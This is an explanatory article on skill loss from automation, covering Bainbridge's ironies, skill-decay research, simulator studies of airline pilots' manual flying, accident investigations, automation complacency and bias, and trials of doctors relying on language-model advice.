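# Skill loss after automation, and whether AI advisors could weaken moral judgment

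## What it means to lose a skill to automation, and how the loss is measured

Automation moves a task from a person to a machine. The person usually still supervises the machine or steps in when it cannot manage a case, so it matters how well people can still do the job when the machine stops. Engineers and psychologists first studied this in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Now that AI systems read medical images, write programs and answer questions in ordinary language, researchers also study doctors, accountants, students and programmers. Some philosophers worry about moral deskilling, the possibility that people who take their moral problems to a chatbot will lose some of their practiced ability to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and act on the result.

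To find out whether people lose moral skill, researchers have to measure moral skill itself. Two other kinds of evidence are easily mistaken for such a measurement. If pilots fly worse by hand after years of autopilot, they have lost a technical skill, and if a chatbot's advice changes what people think about a dilemma, it has influenced their opinion.

### The terms

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. An adult who could once add up a shopping bill mentally, but no longer can after twenty years of using calculators, has been deskilled. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training. Someone who learns to drive in a car that parks itself may never learn to park. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with a third, mis-skilling, for people who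 absorb a machine's mistakes into their own way of working. It also points out that experienced doctors have gaps in their skills. A clinician with decades of practice may never have developed much skill with a condition they rarely see, so they have little skill there to lose.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid for mental work a person would otherwise do alone, such as following satellite navigation instead of remembering a route. It is often sensible, and it amounts to deskilling only if the person later does worse without the aid.

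Two further terms describe how people behave while the machine is running. Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable machine too little and so missing its failures. For example, someone whose bills are paid automatically may stop reading bank statements and miss a duplicate payment. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A driver may follow navigation directions into a closed road, or back into a post because the parking sensor didn't beep. Both can happen on the first day with a new machine, before any skill has had time to fade.

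How much a lost skill matters depends on the skill. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm, because calculators are very reliable and arithmetic is a well-bounded skill. They worry more about language models, which people use for reasoning, writing and judgment together. Those abilities support one another, and people need them to tell when the model is wrong.

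### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why partial automation causes trouble is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about the operators of industrial process plants. It begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator still does the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the machine.

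When a machine takes over routine work, operators lose the practice that maintained their skills. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. The fine timing this requires fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching screens may be a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens.

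When something breaks, the operator has to take over in abnormal conditions, which call for unusual actions and more skill than average. A rusty operator also has trouble telling what is wrong, since an odd reading might come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

Bainbridge also points out that even operators who have kept their skills lack a picture of the plant's current state when they are called in suddenly. Operators who run a plant by hand carry this picture in their heads, and some came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build it up. Monitoring the plant more closely does little to help, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

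The problem can also take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still rely on skills that their successors will never learn. Bainbridge says that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most spending on training. She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. She was wary of computers that only give advice, because an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

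Bainbridge did not measure operators before and after automation, so the argument depends on its premises. The most important premise, that skills fade when people stop using them, has its own research literature.

### Which skills fade, and how fast

The largest synthesis is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who did not use what they had learned lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy, about 13 months on tests of speed, and 11 months on tests that combined the two. People seem to stay fast for longer than they stay accurate, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks.

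The clearest difference in how quickly skills fade is between cognitive and physical tasks. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that synthesis, cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues in which performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) In Tatel's own data, complex tasks held up better than simple ones, perhaps because they take more effort to learn. Real-world tasks also held up better than laboratory tasks, but the two effects are hard to separate because the laboratory tasks were simpler.

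Many older studies found that step-by-step procedures fade sooner than continuous control skills, such as steering or riding a bicycle. *The Doing*, Gawron's 2019 review of this older work, describes a 1972 experiment on simulated space flight. Control of the vehicle declined only moderately in the first three months without practice, while performance on procedures had dropped sharply after one month. This pattern is uncertain, because Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, Tatel found the expected pattern on only one of three types of measure, and a 1976 review that Gawron quotes attributed the difference in retention to how well organized the tasks were.

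There is more agreement about how the learner affects skill loss. The reviews Gawron collects repeatedly identify the level a person had reached before practice stopped as the best predictor of their later level. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had even infrequent chances to perform, sometimes just an earlier test.

These rates probably understate the loss. Nearly half the gaps between training and test in Tatel's main analyses were a week or shorter. In 122 results with longer gaps, people had apparently improved, which Tatel attributes partly to relearning during the test and partly to people trading speed for accuracy. The rates also come from people who mostly stopped performing a task, whereas automation often leaves them doing some of it. And because the synthesis excluded skills without a physical component, it can't provide a monthly rate for diagnosis,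 auditing or moral judgment. Arthur's comparison hints that such skills might fade faster, but its cognitive tasks included memorizing nonsense syllables.

### Taking the machine away

To learn whether automation itself has caused people to lose a skill, researchers need a withdrawal test. This measures how well people perform unaided after a period of using a machine, and compares that with how well they performed before, or with the performance of people who never had the machine. Such tests are still scarce for AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covered 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned recent AI tools, and most of those relied on self-reports.

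The simplest study design follows the same people over time. A Polish study, for example, compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI. The weakness is that workloads also grow and the mix of patients shifts in the meantime. If a study tracks a department rather than individuals, the average can fall without anyone getting worse, because newcomers who never had the skill replace veterans who retire.

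Random assignment deals with most of this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help that was cheap for some and expensive for others, then alone again. A third group never had AI. Between the two unaided phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correct answers a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. One would expect this order if help displaces learning, but the difference between the cheap-help group and the group without AI did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Since all three groups improved, any harm was slower learning, not the loss of an existing skill. Scores achieved with AI also overestimated how well people would do without it, so performance with the aid is a poor guide to ability.

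When researchers cannot randomly assign people to careers and have no earlier records, they compare people who have had more practice with people who have had less. A 1967 study in Gawron's review found that military pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties. Such a comparison can be misleading if the better pilots were assigned the regular flying duties to begin with.

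### Three reasons for a worse score

A low score on a withdrawal test may mean that the person has lost the ability, still has it but is putting in less effort or attention, or never acquired it.

Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 unaided after two years of working with a machine. An earlier unaided score of 80 would show a decline, but if the translator never scored above 60 unaided, no skill has been lost. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible way for AI to damage a skill, because earlier assessments show what the person could do. Deskilling is visible in this way only if someone tested people without the machine and kept the results.

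Suppose a translator who once scored 80 now scores 60. The next step is to raise the stakes by offering a bonus or warning that the text contains traps. If the score returns to 80 the same afternoon, the translator still had the ability but hadn't been trying hard. If it stays at 60, the translator should practice, because people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Gawron quotes a 1972 review in which people typically regained their old level in under half the original number of training trials. A translator who recovers in a few weeks what once took years had lost the skill, while one who improves at a beginner's pace probably never had it.

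Real cases will often combine reduced effort with lost ability, and the first can lead to the second. In the mathematical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI help replaces effort, effort maintains skill, and people with more help end up with less skill. They can also end up less productive, depending partly on how fast unused skill decays, but they do not if it hardly decays.

### When the aid is still worth having

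Losing some skill can be a fair price for a good machine. Let U0 be unaided performance before adoption, U1 unaided performance after it, A performance with the aid, and q the share of cases in which the aid is available. Average performance after adoption is qA + (1 − q)U1. Adoption pays if this exceeds U0, and when A is greater than U1 that means

q > (U0 − U1) / (A − U1)

Suppose a clinic scores 80 before adoption and 90 with the aid, but its staff then score only 70 when the aid is unavailable. The threshold is 10/20, so the aid must be available in more than half of all cases for adoption to be a gain. If the staff fall to 60, it must be available in more than two thirds. If they lose no skill, any availability is a gain.

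A has to be the performance of real people using the real machine, including errors caused by complacency and bias. The formula also treats all cases alike, but according to Bainbridge, the cases left to the unaided person are the hardest. Suppose the aid covers 90 percent of cases and unaided performance drops from 80 to 40. The average still rises to 85, but one patient in ten now gets care half as good as before.

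U1 depends on q. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of firms and their workers, people need and exercise the human skill less often as the AI becomes more reliable. A threshold calculated from first-year skill levels may therefore be too low by the fifth year.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models how AI use spreads through a population. In the model, skill loss doesn't change the threshold for adopting AI, but it does affect whether people can return to working alone. The invented clinic shows why adopting AI and giving it up might differ. When the clinic adopted the aid, its score on the cases the aid covered rose 10 points, from 80 to 90. Once its staff have slipped to 70 without the aid, switching it off lowers the score by 20 points.

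## Airline pilots and manual flying

An airliner's autopilot can handle most of a flight, but the pilots have to take over when it disconnects or a computer fails. They get little practice at this. Pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Two simulator experiments tested how well working pilots fly without the automation. In the first, pilots still handled the aircraft well but made serious navigation mistakes. In the second, pilots who rarely landed an aircraft flew less accurately than those who landed often.

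### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Flying without automation takes two kinds of skill. The pilot has to scan the instruments and move the controls, and also has to know where the aircraft is, work out what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of skill in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. A second pilot in the simulator carried out tasks they delegated but, unlike a real copilot, gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

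To test instrument scanning and control, the researchers varied the level of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the route. At the middle level, the pilots steered by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, while an autothrottle managed engine power. At the lowest level, which pilots call flying on raw data, they steered and set the power themselves from the basic instruments. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. To save time, the researchers tested the autopilot only on the arrival.

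Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error, as did drifting so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. Two radio beams mark the correct path on the approach. The localizer shows the runway's centerline, and the glide slope shows the angle of descent.

| Share of assignments missed | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
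| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: localizer | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glide slope | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | not tested | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |
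| Missed approach: altitude | not tested | 0% | 6% |

Many of these percentages represent only one or two pilots. The level of automation made a statistically significant difference only to speed control during the missed approach, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The paper's text reverses this result, but its table is clear.) Casner and colleagues concluded that scanning and control were largely intact, with some "rustiness". They also found no link between recent practice and performance on the arrival or the approach. However, the experiment could hardly have detected one, because only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with all the automation off.

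The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, and asked the pilots to navigate by ground radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, but none had practiced it recently. Fifteen could still tune a beacon, and fifteen could fly to it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots read a descent aloud from their chart and then didn't descend. Four never set the final course to the runway, and passed at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Another three misplaced that point by at least three miles. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six then climbed away on the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the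 exercise without an error.

The researchers also switched off the system that alerts pilots to faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters. Those five and seven others strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator went wrong, only nine pilots worked out what had happened.

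In the third failure, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn that the wings were about to stall, or lose lift. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. The seven who said they at least sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures rather than teach a general method for sorting out strange ones.

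The skills that held up may have been the ones the pilots still used. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, whereas none practiced navigating by beacon. Physical skills may also last longer than mental ones, and Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) quotes Casner comparing physical skills to tying shoes or riding a bike. But the difference in practice makes it hard to tell from these pilots whether that is true.

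An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their model, avoids this problem. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped all their flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' control skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly. This result agrees with the space-flight experiment in Gawron's review, though the larger syntheses are less clear.

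### What the pilots were thinking about

Automation gives pilots time to follow the progress of the flight, and airlines expect them to do so. For example, when the flight management computer works out a new point to start descending, the crew is supposed to check it with a rough calculation. Pilots who do this on every flight keep practicing navigation even though the computer is doing the work, unlike those who program the route and stop paying attention.

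Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, 12 percent when they steered with the flight director and 7 percent when they flew on raw data.

The more often pilots' minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure, with a correlation of 0.76. Mind-wandering was not significantly related to errors in course, speed or altitude when the pilots were steering. Casner and colleagues think the weaker pilots may have fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigates, and lost the skill as a result.

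The evidence for this is thin. John Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such an expensive simulator. Still, a sample that small leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the usual calculation, a correlation of 0.56 among 16 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also measured attention and errors on the same day, so a pilot who was distracted that day could have made mistakes without having lost any skill. Distraction probably doesn't explain everything, because the pilots' minds wandered only 5 percent of the time when they had to navigate without the computer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how attentively each pilot had followed the automation over the preceding years. Laboratory researchers have studied lapses in monitoring more directly, but as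 failures to notice a fault, not as a cause of skill loss.

### The manual approach to Munich

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann ran a larger test of hand-flying, reported in *Flying the Needles* (2016). A European airline's scheduling department randomly selected 126 of its pilots. The study grouped them by rank, captain or first officer (the copilot), and by fleet, the short-haul Airbus A320 or the larger, long-haul A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar reanalyzed the same flights in *Stirring the Pot* (2018) and described the four groups in detail.

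| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a full-motion simulator, with a gusty wind, light rain and cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to follow the localizer and glide slope beams by hand. The simulator recorded deviations from each beam in dots, the units marked on the pilot's display. In a licensing test, a pilot may stray no more than one dot to either side.

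In the most demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet, long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the correct path as short-haul pilots. They typically deviated from the localizer by 0.24 to 0.28 dots, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for short-haul pilots, and from the glide slope by 0.31 to 0.41 dots, compared with 0.17 to 0.18. These are ranges because Haslbeck and colleagues calculated separate averages for pilots who kept correcting their path and pilots who tolerated a steady offset. The gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots was generally smaller just above the runway.

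Total experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice. In *Flying the Needles*, fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and age and rank had only minor effects. If skill simply faded with the years since flight school, long-haul first officers would have outflown short-haul captains, who were older and had left about six years earlier.

An earlier paper from the same research group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared the two most extreme groups. Seven of 27 long-haul captains strayed beyond the licensing limits at some point, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. About a quarter of the long-haul captains would therefore have failed a licensing check on that approach. These pilots probably overlap with the later sample, so the result is more useful for judging how much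 the difference matters than as independent confirmation.

The comparison's main weakness is that the two fleets fly different aircraft. The A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers think pilots can control both with similar precision, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of practice. Another weakness is that all the pilots worked for one airline.

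The comparison also does not isolate automation. Both groups flew highly automated aircraft, and long-haul pilots land less often partly because their flights are longer. The experiment is good evidence that hand-flying skills suffer when pilots rarely use them, and automation is one reason they rarely do.

The averages in the table also suggest that the skill may come back. Age and years since flight school rise from short-haul first officer to long-haul first officer, short-haul captain and then long-haul captain, which suggests that pilots at this airline move through the jobs in that order. If so, many of the short-haul captains had already spent years flying long-haul, and frequent landings had since restored their accuracy. The researchers similarly recommend that long-haul pilots switch fleets more often or fly a mixture of routes. But they tested each pilot only once, so they could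 not observe anyone's flying get worse or recover.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured differences of a tenth of a dot. A pilot can become half as accurate and still pass Casner's test. Most of the long-haul captains in the 2014 paper stayed within one dot throughout, so Casner would probably have called their skills "largely intact" as well.

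Casner could easily have missed a general loss of accuracy, because he compared pilots with themselves at different levels of automation and had no group of pilots who landed every other day. His pilots flew the 747, a long-haul aircraft, so they had more in common with Haslbeck's weaker groups than with his stronger ones.

Casner's pilots were also paid volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues warn that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for tests of manual flying. The results may therefore overstate how well pilots fly by hand. In another experiment, summarized by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers on instruments without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every maneuver fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's license.

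The measure and the missing comparison group can account for most of the difference in results, though the weather in Haslbeck's simulated Munich flight may also have exposed weaknesses that a calmer flight would have hidden. Together, the experiments suggest that pilots who seldom fly by hand keep enough control to avoid gross errors in most situations but lose a good deal of precision. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test navigation or fault diagnosis, so Casner's more worrying findings, which concern those skills, still rest mainly on 16 pilots and the 1971 experiment. Neither team followed pilots over time or had earlier scores to compare with the new ones.

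### What accident investigators can establish

People who worry that automation erodes pilots' skills often cite two crashes. Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. After ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled.

FlightGlobal reported that the French investigators attributed the accident to the temporary loss of airspeed data combined with the pilots' failure to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The investigators attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", and said that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had made the problem worse.

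The pilots may never have had this skill, so their case looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. Both copilots had practiced approaching a stall only at low altitude, during basic training and in one or two simulator sessions where they knew the warning was coming. They had no opportunity to fly by hand at cruising altitude. Other pilots probably had the same gap, since almost all of Casner's pilots also flew into a stall warning when their airspeed readings were false.

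Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco on July 6, 2013. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, determined that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent during the visual approach, the flying pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and their delay in abandoning the landing once they knew the aircraft was too low and too slow. The first contributing factor it listed was complexities in the autothrottle and autopilot systems that the manuals described inadequately.

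The four elements do not include loss of skill, but the investigators discussed it elsewhere. In slides for the board's meeting, the NTSB noted that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible and that its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. It wrote that the flying pilot was "experienced but lacked critical flying skills" and concluded that more manual flying would improve pilots' ability to cope with changes while maneuvering. But this pilot had never before flown a visual approach without a glide slope outside the simulator, and "lacked" could mean either that the pilot had lost the skills or had never had them.

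Investigators can reconstruct what a crew did, compare it with the correct procedure and find gaps in the training. To show that the pilots had lost a skill, they would also need a record of the same pilots doing better in the past. When they say that more practice would help, they are predicting from one flight. They may well be right, but they have no similar crew with more practice for comparison.

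### What regulators recommend, and whether it works

The FAA issued a safety alert about manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* In fuller guidance from 2022, which it lists as active, the FAA tells airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights. It says pilots should at least periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights, with various parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when this is safe, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

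None of this is binding. The FAA even advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". US rules do require some manual flying in training, including stall recovery, instrument arrivals and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA cautions that pilots' scores on many standard exercises may not reflect their underlying skill because they know the exercises so well, and it recommends adding unexpected situations. Casner's results are consistent with this, since practice with puzzling instruments had not helped his pilots.

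European regulators are warier of practice with passengers aboard. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin revised in June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights, but asks them to assess carefully when pilots should do it. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA's recommendations are not mandatory either, because the agency decided that the safety concern did not justify a binding directive.

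EASA also wants airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying leads to larger deviations. This is a sensible way to make manual flying practice safer, but it can also discourage pilots from practicing. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines, presented in collaboration with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the monitoring system will flag their mistakes, and that less experienced pilots practice least. Thirty percent of the airlines admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. Respondents disagreed about whether some practice should be compulsory.

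A rule requiring manual flying practice would need to specify how often pilots must practice. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, notes that current rules do not require regular manual practice between annual proficiency checks. He proposes a training program based on a forgetting curve, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R(0) is the pilot's initial skill, R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. He treats 80 percent of initial skill as the acceptable minimum.

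The answer depends almost entirely on λ, the rate of skill loss. Pilots who lose 30 percent of a skill in four months reach the 80 percent limit after about two and a half months, while those who lose 10 percent reach it after eight and a half. Leonidov takes the 30 percent figure for mental skills from Casner and colleagues, but they measured no such decline. He seems to have combined the four-month break in the 1971 experiment with an unrelated figure from Casner's team, who associated 30 percent of the variation in navigation errors with mind-wandering.

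Nobody appears to have tested whether compulsory practice restores pilots' skills. Haslbeck's short-haul pilots flew better, which makes it plausible that more landings would help, at least with precision. A trial could randomly assign half of an airline's long-haul pilots to extra hand-flying for six months and test everyone on the same manual approach before and after. The tests should also include navigation without the computer and an unfamiliar instrument failure, because pilots could become much smoother on the controls and still lose track of where they are.

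## Missed failures when people monitor automated systems

Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots had lost their navigation skills through inattention to the automation. Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention in the laboratory since the early 1990s, and have found that people who supervise a fairly reliable machine miss many of its failures, sometimes within two hours of first using it. That is too soon for a skill to fade, and the same experiments show that people can spot the failures when they are attentive.

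### Watching gauges while doing something else

In the best-known experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people with no pilot training three simultaneous tasks on a simplified flight simulator. Participants kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick, managed fuel in a set of tanks, and watched engine gauges for abnormal readings. An automated system also monitored the gauges and normally corrected faults itself. When it missed one, the participant was supposed to step in.

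For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Over four half-hour sessions, participants with the variable system caught 82 percent of the faults the system missed, compared with 33 percent for participants with a constant system. The constant and variable systems were about equally reliable on average, so the difference does not come from how often the machine failed. People have a reason to monitor a machine when its performance keeps changing.

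In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. People could therefore recognize an abnormal gauge, and missed failures in the first experiment because they were attending to the joystick and the fuel. This is clear evidence that complacency differs from deskilling, because a deskilled operator would have missed the failures in both experiments.

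Even the more reliable system missed a fault about every five minutes. Real machines may run for months between failures, and Bainbridge's warning about how long people can watch an uneventful display suggests that people would do worse at monitoring such machines, even if they had no other task.

### Pilots and a fire that wasn't there

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in simulated flight. They divided it into errors of omission, when people miss a problem because no alert came, and errors of commission, when people follow a wrong alert or wrong advice. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they tested 25 airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. The automation failed to carry out some of the pilots' instructions, such as a change of altitude, without alerting them. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures, although their displays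 showed what had gone wrong.

The pilots also saw a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine's other readings were normal, yet every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. In a questionnaire, pilots said such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. About two thirds of them also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never displayed. They evidently knew they should confirm a fire before shutting down an engine, and seem to have believed they had done so.

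Every pilot in that study had the automation, so the study cannot show how many failures they would have missed without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without an automated aid on a simpler flight task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The aid made students worse at reading the gauges in front of them, even though they had no long-practiced skill to lose.

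### Attention as the shared cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that missing a fault and obeying a false alarm are overlapping mistakes, and that attention plays the central role in both. When several tasks compete, people move their attention away from the one the machine is handling. Eye-tracking evidence fits this account. Air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft after their automated aid failed had looked at the radar less often.

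Some people check information that contradicts the machine and follow the machine anyway, because they don't really take in what they see. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention therefore covers what people process as well as where they look.

Their model also explains why complacency can grow. When a person skips a check and nothing bad happens because the machine was right, they become more likely to skip the next one. A noticeable failure makes them more watchful, but highly reliable machines rarely fail noticeably.

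According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training, instructions and teamwork cannot prevent automation bias. Two experiments suggest that training can still reduce these problems, though it cannot be relied on to eliminate them. When Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias in a 2000 experiment, the students made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), participants who experienced a few failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

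Experience also helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
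| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted the machine's wrong suggestions far better than beginners did, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. If experience protects people by giving them an independent opinion to compare with the machine's, a doctor who loses diagnostic skill would also lose some of that protection.

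### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can present a wrong diagnosis in confident, fluent prose, and many people expect this to worsen automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. But researchers have begun to test how doctors respond when a language model is wrong.

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted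 in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent of cases with flawed ones.

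These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of that difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation study that did compare 223 doctors and other health professionals with their baseline performance. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

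Half the cases in the Pakistani trial came with bad advice, which is probably far more than doctors would meet in practice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own mistakes instead. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the model's answer with passages from medical sources. They judged whether each passage supported that answer and decided whether to change their own.

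The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so on balance the model helped them. But this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

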